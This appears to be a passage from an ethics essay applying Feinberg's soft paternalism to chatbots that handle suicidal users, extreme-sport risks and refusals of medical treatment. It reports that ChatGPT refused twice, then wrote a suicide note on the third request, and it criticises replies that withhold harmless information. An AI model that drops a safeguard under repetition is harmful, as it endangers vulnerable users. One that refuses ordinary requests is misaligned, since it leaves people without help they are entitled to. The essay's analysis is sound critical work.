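McBain and colleagues at the RAND Corporation (2025) tested whether chatbots can distinguish degrees of danger. Thirteen clinicians sorted 30 questions about suicide into five levels of risk, from very low to very high. The researchers then put each question to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini 100 times. None of the three directly answered any question at the highest level, while ChatGPT and Claude always answered those at the lowest. At the levels in between, how often the chatbots answered didn't reliably follow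 the clinicians' ratings. Feinberg's variable standard requires gradation at these middle levels, where most of the doubtful requests lie.

Those models are now old, but newer ones still fail, as Stamatis and colleagues found when they sent GPT-5.2 dangerous requests about self-harm. All these tests grade what the chatbot wrote, so they can't show whether a better reply leads anyone to call a friend or get through the night.

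### A lost job and a rope

One example in OpenAI's Model Spec falls in this middle range. A user has lost their job, can't pay the rent and asks where to buy a rope. The approved reply expresses concern, tells the user they are not alone and suggests a crisis line. The rejected reply offers brief sympathy, then lists the kinds of shop that sell rope. OpenAI objects that the second reply "ignores the self-harm implication."

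Chatbots have missed such implications before. Futurism reports that Stanford researchers gave GPT-4o a message of the same form, with news of a lost job followed immediately by a factual question that would have worried most listeners. The researchers used it to illustrate how chatbots fail to react to obvious signs of distress.

OpenAI is right that the model should react when a user who can't pay the rent wants rope. But the user may be moving out and need the rope for furniture, rather than be suicidal. In the approved reply, the model doesn't ask which is true, and it leaves a user who isn't suicidal no obvious way to get an answer.

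Refusing to name a shop also protects almost nobody, since everyone knows where to buy rope. Any protection has to come from what the chatbot says while it has the user's attention. The psychologist Ursula Whiteside, who runs a nonprofit for people with suicidal thoughts, told NPR that if she knew someone was suicidal, she would talk about those thoughts before anything else. She would ask what the thoughts had been like that day, when the first one came and what had happened just before. A chatbot that doesn't yet know whether the user is suicidal could say that losing a job and a home is a lot to bear, and ask directly about suicidal thoughts.

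This would be a temporary intervention in Feinberg's sense, because it delays help over a concern the user can address. If the user replies that the van is coming on Saturday and the wardrobe won't fit, the chatbot can help with the move and perhaps ask where they will be sleeping. The reply could be a lie, but the chatbot would lose very little by accepting it. A user who expects an ordinary conversation instead of a refusal may also be more willing to tell the truth.

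OpenAI's rule against asking about intent concerns illicit requests and doesn't clearly forbid this question. The answer matters whether or not the chatbot mentions a shop, because a user who says yes needs a different conversation.

### Sophie Rottenberg

Sophie Rottenberg, a public health policy analyst, had left her job in Washington, D.C., and spent the summer of 2024 traveling. That fall, anxious and sleeping badly, she moved in with her parents in Ithaca, New York. Her father, a psychologist who studies depression, helped her find a therapist. She died by suicide in early February 2025, at 29. Her parents, her best friend and her therapist had not known she was suicidal.

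Months later, the friend asked to see Rottenberg's laptop and found nearly 1,800 pages of conversation with ChatGPT. Her mother, the journalist Laura Reiley, shared them with NPR. Rottenberg had mostly used the chatbot for ordinary tasks such as recipes and cover letters, but she had also given it a popular prompt from Reddit that made it act as a therapist called Harry. She asked Harry about sleep, medication and morning routines, and told it she was having suicidal thoughts.

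The chatbot praised her courage and gave her a six-step plan that included seeing a professional, writing down emergency contacts and calling 988, the American crisis line that anyone can call or text. It is not known whether she ever contacted the line. Later she asked the chatbot to write a note to her parents. It refused twice, and wrote the note when she asked a third time.

Much of this would count as good behavior by the standards of the published tests. The chatbot recognized the danger and referred her to the right places. Whiteside, who read the log for NPR, thought the chatbot had responded to Rottenberg's requests but not to her state of mind. It never explored why she didn't want to tell her therapist, though shame seemed to be part of the reason. Reiley thought her daughter found the advice easy to ignore, "probably because it was a lot of bullet points."

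The third request shows a different kind of failure, in which a refusal gives way because the person repeats the request. This is worse than a weak safeguard. It is also the opposite of a temporary intervention, since only the person's persistence has changed, and persistence in a suicidal person is a reason for more concern. OpenAI acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards could break down in long conversations, and it later reported over 95 percent reliability on a set of hard long conversations.

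Reiley believes that without the chatbot, her daughter's distress would have shown in her relationships with real people, and that her daughter might still be alive. Nobody can know whether this is true, since many people hid suicidal thoughts from their families long before chatbots existed, and Rottenberg might have told no one even without one. But if Reiley is right, a chatbot can harm someone in this situation without breaking any rule, by making it easier to bear not telling anyone else.

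NPR's account also raises the question of whether OpenAI should have alerted someone. The usual arguments for an alert all applied, since Rottenberg had disclosed suicidal thoughts over months, there was time to act, and the people who could have helped were in the same house. But she had apparently chosen not to tell them, and she had no way to choose in advance someone OpenAI could alert.

### A contact chosen in advance

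OpenAI has since created one. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (OpenAI, May 2026) describes an optional feature that lets an adult user name another adult, who has a week to accept. If automated monitoring suggests a serious risk of self-harm, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify this person and offers ways to start a conversation with them. Trained staff then review the case, aiming to finish within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact receives a short message saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way and suggesting that they check in. The message contains no details of the chat.

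An hour is quick for a human review, but many crises develop faster. In Kattimani and colleagues' study, the median time from first suicidal thought to attempt was 30 minutes. The feature is better suited to someone like Rottenberg, who wrote about her suicidal thoughts for months.

People also have to know the feature exists. For NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), the reporter Rhitu Chatterjee asked her editor and several other users, none of whom had seen it mentioned. A colleague who opened a new account wasn't told about it either. When she asked ChatGPT's voice mode about it, it suggested she was thinking of some other app. OpenAI said that the feature didn't yet work with voice, and that ChatGPT "may" suggest it to a distressed user who is typing. The company reported "good adoption" but gave no numbers.

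Holly Wilcox, who directs a suicide prevention center at Johns Hopkins, would prefer OpenAI to offer the feature to everyone before any emergency. She also pointed out to NPR that a user can open another account, and that a declined invitation could cause distress. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, doubted that a chatbot could persuade people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts, since they often believe they are a burden. But people in Whiteside's support groups, who had been through such crises, wanted an option like this that they could set up while thinking clearly.

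Their wish has the form of an advance instruction, a choice made while competent about how others should treat one later. If a user signs up in spring and doesn't object in November, the alert is not paternalistic, because the user asked for it. The case is harder if the user now begs ChatGPT not to tell anyone, because an alert would then override their present judgment for their own good.

Sending the alert is soft paternalism only if the reason for it is that the user's present wish for silence may not be voluntary enough, or that someone needs to find out whether it is. The user's earlier consent is not enough by itself. A friend who is asked only to check in is well placed to find out, and knows the user far better than any reviewer does. The earlier consent does make a mistaken alert less of a wrong, because the user accepted the chance of false alarms and chose who would receive them.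 Reviewers can therefore reasonably act on weaker evidence than they would need before calling a stranger or the police.

OpenAI did not make the instruction binding. Users can remove their contact at any time, so someone who reads the warning could delete the contact before the reviewers finish. Since Feinberg let people bind themselves in advance, he could accept a version in which users choose a day's delay before a removal takes effect. The delay would protect someone whose resolve fails during a crisis, but it would also leave someone who had named a controlling partner exposed for another day. It should therefore be optional, off by default, and available only after users have read about that danger.

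### Crisis lines and fear of the police

Some American states require operators of companion chatbots to respond to suicidal users. New York's law, which took effect in November 2025, requires them to make reasonable efforts to detect suicidal thoughts and to refer users to a crisis service. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, requires them to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, including a referral when a user expresses suicidal thoughts. Under the California law, operators must also publish the protocol and, from July 2027, report each year how many referrals they made.

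Neither law requires a company to call the police or a relative. Users can ignore a referral, so it is hardly paternalistic and doesn't require a judgment about whether they are acting voluntarily. But a count of referrals measures how often a phone number appeared on a screen, and a company could raise its count by showing the phone number to more people who don't need it.

Critics fear that such scripts drive people away. Someone who has just admitted to a suicidal thought may take an immediate referral to a helpline as a sign that the conversation is over. They may also be afraid of what will happen if they call. *From involuntary incarceration to Medically Assisted Suicide* reports that some helplines respect a caller's refusal of help, while others organize what it calls "invasive rescues." A person in crisis is unlikely to know which kind they are calling.

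Some evidence suggests that force makes people hide suicidal thoughts later. Jones, Gius and colleagues (2021) interviewed 40 people aged 16 to 27 who had been in a psychiatric hospital against their will. Most said it had damaged their trust, and some of them later concealed suicidal feelings even from clinicians they still saw. The group was small, and interviews can't show how many people hospitalization saved. Borecky, Thomsen and Dubov argue in *Reweighing the Ethical Tradeoffs in the Involuntary Hospitalization of Suicidal Patients* that psychiatrists have often neglected such harms, and they call for research into more effective alternatives.

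Supporters of referrals reply that a crisis line connects people to someone who can assess the danger and stay with them, which a chatbot can't do as well. Wilcox told NPR that a person who intends to die needs a human trained in assessing that risk. A company that dropped referrals because some users dislike them would leave others without help they might have used.

Both sides could accept a better referral. OpenAI's Spec rejects a reply that merely tells a suicidal user to find a therapist and gives a number, and one that expresses discomfort and changes the subject. The approved reply acknowledges what the user said before it mentions a crisis line. It could also explain what usually happens on a call, including whether the service ever sends the police without the caller's agreement. Some people would decide against calling if they knew the police might come, but concealing this would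 be a benevolent lie, and those who discovered it would have good reason not to trust the next referral.

Calling the police on a user's behalf is much harder to defend, because each mistaken call makes other users less willing to confide. It could be justified when a user has described an attempt that is under way or about to begin, and nobody else, such as a friend, can reach them in time. Doubts about whether the user is acting voluntarily are also strongest then.

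### Delay without detention

Feinberg's officer can hold a man until somebody finds out whether he means it. A chatbot can't detain anyone, but it can and should refuse to describe a method, and it can sometimes keep the person talking. If half of a group of survivors went from thought to attempt in under half an hour, then half an hour of conversation may matter a great deal, but the conversation needs to end with another person in the room. Vaile Wright of the American Psychological Association told NPR that companies design general chatbots to keep people engaged for as long as possible. A chatbot that becomes someone's only confidant prolongs the delay without using it to bring in another person.

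Wilcox suggested that a trained person could join the conversation and ask what is going on. This would come closest to Feinberg's tribunal, because a human could weigh the user's answers and respond to them. The user also would not need to find the courage to dial a number. But it would require many trained people, since even if only one in a hundred of the 1.35 million weekly users accepted the offer, there would be 13,500 conversations a week.

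A chatbot could also ask permission to write again the next day. *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Postcrisis Suicide Prevention* tested something similar with 843 people who had been hospitalized for depression or suicidal thoughts and had then refused or abandoned further treatment. The researchers sent about half of them short letters several times a year that expressed concern and asked for nothing. In the first two years, significantly fewer people died by suicide in this group than in the group that received no letters. The letters came from a hospital where people had known the patients, so a message generated by software might not have the same effect. But the trial shows that it's possible to protect people who refuse help without overriding their refusal.

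Whether a user can rebut the presumption in a chat depends on what is presumed. A chatbot may presume that a user is in danger, and an ordinary explanation can rebut that. For example, someone who has lived with suicidal thoughts for years might explain that tonight is no worse than usual and that their sister is staying over. That should be enough to prevent an alert, though the chatbot still shouldn't help them plan a suicide.

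Feinberg presumes that a wish to die is nonvoluntary. That presumption is far harder to rebut without a panel, because someone in despair can explain their reasons entirely coherently. In places that permit assisted dying, people can make their case to doctors in person. A chatbot can explain that process accurately and does not need to judge the case itself.

A chatbot should therefore never treat the presumption that a suicidal choice is not voluntary enough as rebutted when someone asks for a method. The rare person whose choice was voluntary enough will lose the chatbot's help, but nobody will detain them. The presumption covers only that choice, so a suicidal person who asks about tenants' rights, wants to argue about whether life has meaning, or needs a name for a new puppy is still entitled to an answer.

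## Extreme sports

Climbers, jumpers and divers accept danger for the sake of something else and usually want to survive, so the presumption against a wish to die doesn't apply to them. But if the danger is great enough, an onlooker may still doubt that anyone in their right mind would choose it.

### Deaths per climb and per jump

*Mountaineers on Mount Everest* (Huey, Carroll and colleagues, 2020) covers 3,408 people who made their first attempt on Everest between 2006 and 2019, about 1.0 percent of whom died. BASE jumpers parachute from cliffs, bridges and buildings. *BASE Jumping in the Lauterbrunnen Valley* (Brodmann Maeder, Andenmatten and colleagues, 2023) counts 39 deaths in ten years at a famous Swiss site. Nobody had counted the jumps, but local estimates ranged from 5,000 to 20,000 a year, which puts the risk of death between 0.02 and 0.08 percent per jump.

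Everest looks far deadlier partly because a climb takes weeks and a jump takes minutes. At the Lauterbrunnen rates, a jumper reaches the 1 percent risk of an Everest climb after between 13 and 50 jumps. If every jump were equally dangerous, 150 jumps would carry a 3 to 11 percent risk of death.

Freediving, or diving on a single breath, is harder to compare. *Trends in competitive freediving accidents* (Allinger, Melikhov and Lemaître, 2024) found that competitors lost consciousness in 1,282 of 38,789 official attempts, or 3.3 percent, but it didn't report deaths. *Snorkelling and Breath-Hold Diving Fatalities in Australia* (Lippmann, 2025) reviewed 317 deaths, up to 34 of which followed extended breath-holding, but it had no count of dives, so a death rate can't be calculated from it. Losing consciousness is much less likely to kill a diver if somebody is watching. Eight of those 34 people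 died in swimming pools, six of them with others nearby who weren't watching closely.

These figures leave a lot out. The Everest rate excludes hired porters, unusual routes, and the 2014 and 2015 seasons, when an avalanche and then an earthquake closed the mountain. It also averages over large differences between climbers. Among those aged 60 or over, 4.1 percent died. About one in ten climbers in that age group who reached the summit died on the way down, but that rate is based on only about fifty people. The BASE jumping study covers only people who needed rescue or treatment, or who died. Most of those whose experience was known had made more than 50 BASE jumps, but that doesn't show that experience fails to protect jumpers, because most people who jump in the area studied may be experienced.

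### Whether danger alone casts doubt

Feinberg doesn't think extreme risk alone justifies stopping anyone. But he also has a presumption against acts that few calm, normal people would choose, and few such people would jump off a cliff with a parachute. In 2016 one website had registered only 2,000 BASE jumpers worldwide. Read literally, the presumption would allow a policeman to hold any of them at the cliff edge until a tribunal had met.

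It makes more sense to ask how many people who do an extreme sport are thinking clearly than how many clear-thinking people do one. For BASE jumping, the usual preparation is reassuring. Most first courses expect about 150 prior skydives, and Brodmann Maeder and colleagues found that 76 of the 83 people whose skydiving history they knew had made more than that. Few impulses last through that much preparation, and drunkenness does not. The training also achieves much of what Feinberg wanted from a temporary intervention, because it takes time, teaches the dangers and puts beginners in front of instructors who may notice that something is wrong.

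A chatbot has little reason to doubt the choice of someone with 300 skydives who asks about a first BASE jump, but more reason to doubt that of someone who has never worn a parachute and wants to jump on Saturday. Great danger raises the standard both choices must meet, but it isn't evidence that either falls short.

People's motives also give less cause for suspicion than onlookers may expect. More than 95 percent of summit attempts on Everest involve bottled oxygen, and climbers rely on weather forecasts and fixed ropes, which suggests that they want to reach the summit and would happily do without much of the danger. Many visitors to the Great Barrier Reef are middle-aged or older tourists doing something they have always wanted to do. Of the 317 people whose deaths Lippmann reviewed, 201 were sightseeing and 47 had never snorkelled before. They may not have thought they were doing anything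 dangerous, which is a better reason to doubt that they chose the risk than a love of danger would be.

### Two climbers on one ridge

Suppose two people each tell a chatbot that they will climb the same snow ridge on Saturday, alone and without a rope. One has climbed it nine times with partners, while the other has only walked up some large hills and watched a video.

Feinberg's five considerations distinguish the experienced climber from the novice. A fall would probably kill either of them, but the novice is much more likely to fall. The experienced climber wants a fast, quiet morning and will probably get one, while the novice wants to reach the summit and may have to turn back. A guide could give the novice nearly everything they want at far less risk. The experienced climber has no such alternative, because company and a rope would spoil the fast, quiet morning. Only the climbers can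 say how much the day is worth to them, but an outsider can see that the novice's plan is unreasonable without knowing this.

An unreasonable risk can still be voluntary, but the most likely explanation for the novice's plan is that they don't know what they are risking. They may not realize that snow that is firm at dawn can be slush by noon, or that stopping a slide with an ice axe takes practice. A conversation can correct this. Many novices who understood the danger would hire a guide or pick an easier mountain. One who understood it and still wanted to go would be making a much more voluntary choice, even with no more climbing skill, because being a poor climber doesn't make someone unable to decide whether to climb.

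If a chatbot refuses to discuss a ridge with a novice because it is too dangerous for beginners, the novice stays ignorant of the danger. If they go anyway, their choice is less voluntary than it could have been, partly because of the refusal. A soft paternalist therefore can't consistently use a person's ignorance of a risk as a reason not to explain it. Withholding a route and timetable is easier to defend, because that may keep the novice at home, but this defense holds only until the novice has understood the explanation.

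Experienced climbers may need some information too. Huey and colleagues found that people who had already attempted another peak in Nepal or on its borders were more likely to reach Everest's summit (67.6 percent did, compared with 61.5 percent of the others) but no less likely to die. The records didn't include climbs in the Alps, the Andes or Alaska. Brodmann Maeder and colleagues suggest that experience lowers a BASE jumper's risk but may also make the jumper more willing to take risks. Someone who has climbed a ridge nine times with partners may overestimate how much those climbs show about going alone. A chatbot can point this out in a sentence before it helps.

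Nepal's parliament has considered limiting Everest permits to people who have already climbed one of the country's peaks above 6,500 meters. There is little evidence in the figures that this would save many lives. About 70 percent of climbers with Nepalese permits between 2015 and 2019 had never summited a peak in Nepal, so the rule would exclude many people, including some who will have fully understood the risk.

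### The first-time chainsaw user

In an example from OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025, a user on a video call gestures at a chainsaw and asks how to use it. In the approved reply, the model says it will assume the user is new to chainsaws, since they haven't discussed the subject before, and recommends professional guidance. The rejected reply tells the user to pick up the saw and start cutting.

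A rebuttable presumption that the user is a beginner works well here. The subject not having come up before is weak evidence of inexperience, but the model's assumption is explicit, so a forester can correct it in a few words. Mistaking a forester for a beginner wastes ten seconds, which is far less serious than the opposite mistake, where someone could lose a leg.

The rest of the reply is weaker, because it tells the beginner nothing about chainsaws. Someone who already has a saw may start it anyway, without knowing that it can kick back toward their face if the tip of the bar touches wood. In the Spec's example about a loose grip on a kitchen knife, OpenAI rejects almost the same sentence about professional guidance as unhelpful. A chainsaw's greater danger is a reason to say more about the risks, though OpenAI does have a reason to treat the two tools differently, since a chainsaw also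 takes more skill and nobody learns to fell a tree from a paragraph of text. A better reply would state the assumption, describe the most common ways that beginners get hurt, list the protective clothing, and recommend a lesson before the first cut. A test that only counted refusals would miss this fault, because the model doesn't refuse anything.

### At home and near the summit

A climber can take weeks to decide whether to attempt a high peak, but may later have to decide, while exhausted and short of oxygen, whether to go on for another hour.

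On Everest, 61.7 percent of deaths between 2006 and 2019 came after the climber had reached the summit, although the descent is a small part of an expedition. Huey and colleagues point out that a death recorded as a fall may have happened because altitude had impaired the climber's thinking or coordination. Nobody can tell from the records how often this happens, or how many climbers had made a bad decision beforehand.

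Climbers also face strong pressure to continue. In 2019, more than 90 percent of those who set out for the top from the high camp reached it, on both crowded and quiet days. Good forecasts and fixed ropes explain much of this success rate, and it doesn't show that people were reckless. But someone who has trained for years, paid for a permit and can see the summit has a lot to lose by turning around. In May 1996, eight people died in a storm on Everest after several climbers had continued past their planned turnaround time.

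Competitive freediving has rules that address this problem. As Allinger and colleagues describe them, divers announce a target before each attempt, and in the depth events they can't go deeper than that target. Divers therefore decide how deep to go while they are breathing normally. After surfacing, a diver has 15 seconds to remove their mask and nose clip, make the "OK" sign and say "I am OK," or the attempt doesn't count. This quickly tests whether the diver can still think and act, without relying on words alone. The rules also put some pressure on divers to reach their target, because they lose points if they fall short.

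A chatbot can help a climber do something similar. Before the climb, it can explain the risks, go through the plan and suggest a fixed time for turning back. Suppose the climber chooses one o'clock, then writes from the mountain at half past one that the summit is only an hour away. The chatbot should remind them of the limit and ask what has changed. A drop in the wind and a better forecast would be new information, but being close to the summit would not, since anyone who sets a turning-back time expects to be close when it matters.

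The chatbot could also ask how much oxygen is left and how long it will last. A climber needs to know this anyway, and a muddled answer would be a warning sign, though a tired person can get a sum wrong and still be fit to decide. Unless the answers give a good reason to go on, the chatbot should firmly advise going down. This is at most soft paternalism, because the chatbot is defending a decision the climber made with a clear head against one they may be too impaired to make. If the climber asked for such a reminder in March, it isn't paternalism.

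Refusing to help a climber who is already on the mountain makes even less sense than refusing one who is still at home. The climber is in danger, and a chatbot that won't discuss the route because they should have turned back may leave them without a safe way down.

### The motorcyclist after the crash

The reasons for intervening so far have all depended on a defect in the person's choice. Donald Regan, a legal scholar and philosopher, looked for one that would apply even without a defect. In the argument associated with Regan (1983), in *Paternalism, Freedom, Identity, and Commitment*, a motorcyclist rides without a helmet because she enjoys it and gives little thought to injury. A crash leaves her disabled and changes her values so much that she is, in the sense that matters, a different person, who never agreed to ride without a helmet. A helmet law would have protected this person from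 the earlier rider, as a speed limit protects pedestrians from drivers.

Santa Clara University's *For Your Own Good* gives a milder version, in which paternalism protects a rider's future self from her earlier shortsightedness. Regan wrote of his own essay that he had reached no general conclusions in which he had much confidence.

Feinberg's reply follows from his idea of sovereignty. The rider and the injured woman are the same person, and her authority over her life covers all of it, including the years after the crash. People limit their later selves whenever they have a child or give up a career. If the injured woman were somebody else, it would also be hard to explain why she should pay the rider's debts or may live in the rider's house.

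Accidents don't always change people in the way the argument needs. *Injuries in extreme sports* describes a study of 35 experienced BASE jumpers, 21 of whom had been in a total of 39 accidents. Some must have gone back to jumping after one accident and then had another. Jumpers who gave up after a crash were probably less likely to be in the study. The argument also works only for injuries, because a rider who dies leaves no later self to protect. Strangely, it would justify saving her from a broken back but not from a broken neck that killed her at once.

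Regan was right that people find it hard to imagine caring about different things. A chatbot can help a climber do so, without overruling them, by asking how they would manage with a damaged spine and describing what daily life with such an injury involves. If the climber has thought about this and still wants to go, the chatbot has no authority to speak for a future person who may never exist and might not agree with it.

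### Porters, partners and rescuers

Few extreme sports endanger only the people who choose them. In Lauterbrunnen, rescuers used helicopters in more than three-quarters of the cases that Brodmann Maeder and colleagues studied. In 20 cases they worked with a line more than 100 meters long, and 21 of the people they rescued were uninjured. On Everest, a 2014 avalanche killed 16 porters. Porters are adults who accept the work, but they are on the mountain largely because other people want to climb it. A chatbot that helps plan an expedition can ask how the company insures its porters and how much it makes them carry, and this isn't paternalism toward the client.

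By Mill's test of definite duties, a parent who spends the rent on a summit permit wrongs their children even if the trip is safe. A climbing partner shares the physical danger, since one roped climber's fall can pull the other off. Suppose the experienced climber decides to take a partner after all and asks the chatbot how to hide recent fainting spells from them. The chatbot should refuse, even if the climber's own choice is fully voluntary, because the partner agreed to the climb in the mistaken belief that the climber is healthy.

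## Refusing medical treatment

Hospitals are the everyday institution closest to Feinberg's tribunal. Unlike climbers, patients routinely have their state of mind assessed. When a patient refuses treatment that would probably save their life, doctors must decide whether the patient is able to make that decision, and a judge may review the doctors' conclusion.

### The test in England and Wales

Decision-making capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Under the Mental Capacity Act 2005, doctors and courts in England and Wales must assume that a person has capacity unless someone establishes otherwise. They may not conclude that a patient lacks it merely because the decision is unwise, and they must first take all practicable steps to help the patient decide. A person lacks capacity only if an impairment or disturbance of the mind or brain, which may be temporary,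 leaves them unable to do one of four things:

- understand the information relevant to the decision
- retain it, even if only briefly
- use or weigh it in making the decision
- communicate the decision by any means

The relevant information includes the foreseeable consequences of deciding either way.

English doctors must presume that a patient has capacity, however strange the refusal, whereas Feinberg presumes against choices that few calm, normal people would make. Lord Donaldson, a senior judge, explained in the Court of Appeal's *Re T* (1992) that an unusual choice matters only if there are other reasons to doubt the patient's capacity, in which case it may "tip the balance." This rule avoids the circular reasoning that Feinberg objected to, in which the choice is the only evidence of the illness.

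The Act also sets the standard of proof. A court can find that a patient lacks capacity if this is more likely than not, whether the patient is refusing a plaster or a heart operation. Under the formula for weighing the two kinds of mistake, a threshold of 50 percent makes sense in a life-or-death case only if forcing treatment on a patient with capacity is as bad as letting a patient without it die. That claim seems too strong for an injection, but less so for amputating a leg while the patient objects.

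Donaldson also used a variable standard, but he applied it to capacity itself: "The more serious the decision, the greater the capacity required." The Act does not require greater capacity for more serious decisions, although a serious decision usually gives the patient more to understand and weigh.

### Miss T and her mother

A patient can pass this test and still be under someone else's control. In July 1992 a woman known as Miss T was in hospital with pneumonia after a road accident. She was 34 weeks pregnant and taking a strong painkiller. Her mother was a devout Jehovah's Witness, but Miss T had never joined the faith. Twice in one day, soon after being alone with her mother, she told staff unprompted that she didn't want a blood transfusion. When she asked about alternatives, a doctor told her that there were other fluids, though they carried oxygen less well, and that a Caesarean seldom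 required a transfusion. She then signed a refusal form that nobody had explained to her. The next night her condition became critical, and her father and boyfriend went to court.

The trial judge found that the patient had been able to decide and that her mother had not overpowered her will. But she had refused blood after false reassurance, and the judge concluded that her refusal didn't cover an emergency in which she might die without a transfusion. The Court of Appeal agreed that doctors could give her blood. Donaldson thought the evidence would also have justified finding that she was too ill and drugged to decide, and that her mother's influence had invalidated the refusal.

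He accepted that relatives may argue as forcefully as they like, provided the patient still decides. Doctors must ask whether she means what she says or is "merely saying it for a quiet life." They should be especially alert if she is tired or in pain, or if the person persuading her is a parent or spouse who appeals to religion.

*The Right to Choose* (1994), a legal commentary, suggests that the court favored paternalism over autonomy in Miss T's borderline case. If so, it was soft paternalism, because the judges' reasons all concerned whether the decision was really hers. None of them held that a patient who had really made such a decision should be overruled.

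### Two cases of gangrene

The same commentary describes *Re C*, which the High Court decided in October 1993. C was 68, had paranoid schizophrenia, and had lived for almost thirty years in Broadmoor, a secure psychiatric hospital. When he developed gangrene in his foot, a surgeon gave him at best a 15 percent chance of surviving without an amputation below the knee. C said he would "rather die with two feet than live with one." The surgeon wouldn't operate without his consent. C accepted antibiotics and a smaller operation to remove dead tissue, and the immediate danger passed. The hospital still refused to promise never to amputate, so C asked the court to forbid it.

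C's own psychiatrist testified that he couldn't make the decision. But nobody had told her that the smaller operation had reduced the danger, and the judge, Mr Justice Thorpe, thought her belief that C was about to die had affected her view of his capacity. A psychiatrist from outside the hospital thought the illness had reduced C's capacity without removing it. C had delusions of persecution, but there was no sign that he blamed the people treating him for the condition of his foot.

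According to The Independent's *Law Report* (1993), Thorpe asked whether C could take in and retain the information, believe it, and weigh it to reach a choice. He found that nobody had shown C lacked sufficient understanding, and he barred the hospital from amputating, then or later, without C's written consent. *A meta-review of literature reviews assessing the capacity of patients* cites a review in which a median of 48 percent of people with schizophrenia (C's illness) or related disorders could make medical decisions.

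The psychiatrist was supposed to assess C's state of mind, but her judgment seems to have depended on how deadly she thought his choice was. A chatbot could easily make the same mistake if it is trained to judge voluntariness mainly on conversations about fatal plans.

In a more recent case, the court authorized an amputation. Mills & Reeve's *Court of Protection authorises lifesaving amputation in a best interests case* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes LE, a 46-year-old woman with schizophrenia and severe gangrene in her fingers and toes. She believed the dead tissue was dirt and that washing would solve the problem. She also said repeatedly that she didn't want to die. A soft paternalist can agree with both rulings, because C knew he might die and preferred that to losing a foot, whereas LE wanted to live and didn't recognize what was likely to kill her.

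### Not believing the doctors

A patient who has no delusions but thinks the doctors are wrong is a harder case. Sudiksha Thirumalesh, who was 19, had a rare degenerative disease and was in multi-organ failure. She was fully conscious and refused to accept that she would soon die. She wanted the chance to try an experimental treatment in North America, and said she wanted to "die trying to live." Two psychiatrists thought she had capacity. The trial judge disagreed, reasoning that someone who doesn't believe information can't use or weigh it.

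The Court of Appeal overturned that decision in *Thirumalesh* (2024), ten months after her death. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Belief and mental capacity*, a commentary by a barrister who took part in the appeal, quotes the judgment at length. A patient's disbelief may show that they can't understand or weigh the information, but it doesn't by itself establish that they lack capacity.

In Feinberg's example, Roe insists that drug X is harmless and Dr. Doe disagrees. Feinberg sides with the doctor, because someone who doesn't believe in a danger hasn't chosen to take the risk. English judges ask whether the patient is able to understand and weigh what the doctors say, and such a patient may still conclude that the doctors are wrong. Feinberg's approach better identifies what a person has really chosen. The English approach gives patients more protection from doctors who mistake disagreement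 for illness, though it will sometimes let a patient die because of a mistaken belief. The English approach seems better for a chatbot, which has less standing than a doctor to insist on its view of the facts.

### Dax Cowart

Doctors have also kept treating a patient after experts found him competent to refuse treatment. Kopelman (2004), in *On Distinguishing Justifiable from Unjustifiable Paternalism*, retells the case of Dax Cowart, who suffered burns over 67 percent of his body in a gas explosion. He demanded from the start that the doctors let him die. He was disoriented and hallucinating at first, so Kopelman thinks they could justify treating him over his objections. Over the following months he became articulate and reasoned clearly, and he never changed his mind. Two psychiatrists found that he could make his own medical decisions, but the burn unit's doctors continued the painful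 treatments.

The surgeons who were to operate on Cowart's hands insisted on consent from him or a court-appointed guardian. He eventually agreed because he thought surgery was the fastest way to get out of the hospital and back to running his own life. It was poor consent, since he gave it partly to escape people who were already ignoring his refusals.

Cowart later became a lawyer and defended patients' rights. He was happy to be alive, but he still insisted that the doctors should have honored his refusal and that the result had not been worth the suffering. The doctors had expected him to regain some sight and some use of his hands, but his own forecast of his disabilities proved more accurate.

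A hard paternalist can fairly count the years the patient was glad to have as a benefit of the treatment, but those years don't justify it on soft paternalist grounds, because his later happiness doesn't show that his refusal was involuntary. The soft paternalist case for treating him ended no later than the psychiatrists' report.

### How often doctors miss incapacity

These cases went to court or were filmed because somebody examined the patient closely. On an ordinary ward, doctors often overlook incapacity. *Does This Patient Have Medical Decision-Making Capacity?* reviewed 43 studies and found that 26 percent of medical inpatients lacked capacity, compared with 2.8 percent of healthy older people. According to *Resident Proficiency in Assessing Medical Decision-Making Capacity*, a study of trainee doctors, clinicians recognize incapacity in only 42 percent of affected patients.

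When clinicians judge that someone lacks capacity, they are usually right. Sessums and Zembrzuska found that clinicians were 7.9 times as likely to make this judgment about a patient who lacked capacity as about one who had it. Of 1,000 inpatients, 260 would lack capacity. Doctors would identify about 109 of them and miss 151. They would also wrongly judge about 39 of the other 740 to be incapable.

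Some incapacity is obvious, but doctors can miss the rest. In *Assessment of the capacity to consent to treatment*, a study of newly admitted patients, 38 of the 52 who lacked capacity were unconscious or otherwise plainly unable to decide, but identifying the other 14 required a psychiatrist. In *Medical Decision-Making Incapacity among Newly Diagnosed Older Patients with Hematological Malignancy*, a quarter of patients starting chemotherapy for blood cancers had some degree of incapacity, and doctors rarely noticed it.

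*End-of-life decision-making capacity in an elderly patient with schizophrenia and terminal cancer* raises the possibility that doctors may miss so many cases of incapacity partly because they tend to presume capacity when a patient accepts the treatment they propose. If so, they probably check capacity more carefully when a patient refuses treatment than the 42 percent suggests.

Structured interviews can help clinicians assess capacity. In the MacCAT-T, the best known, a clinician explains the patient's condition and options, then scores how well the patient understands this information, applies it to their own situation, reasons about the options and expresses a choice. Sessums and Zembrzuska preferred the Aid to Capacity Evaluation (ACE), which is freely available. Using the same interview prevents disagreements caused by asking different questions, but assessors may still disagree about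 how good the answers must be.

*Key components of the mental capacity assessment of patients with anorexia nervosa* shows how wide that disagreement can be. 223 doctors in Japan, Britain and the United States read the same description of a patient. Thirty-one thought she had full capacity, 123 thought it was diminished, and 69 thought she had none. Because they all had the same evidence, a better interview wouldn't have resolved their disagreement. In cases like this one, a company that trains a chatbot on doctors' verdicts may have no agreed verdict for the model to learn.

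### A chatbot between two consultations

*Empowering Patient Autonomy* (Allen, Levy and Wilkinson, 2025) proposes using language models to help obtain consent. A doctor would first talk with the patient about their goals. The patient would then question a clinically validated chatbot whenever and for as long as they liked. The chatbot would write a report for the doctor, covering the patient's questions and worries, gaps in their understanding, and any sign that they lacked capacity or weren't choosing freely. The doctor would discuss those points with the patient and make the final check of consent.

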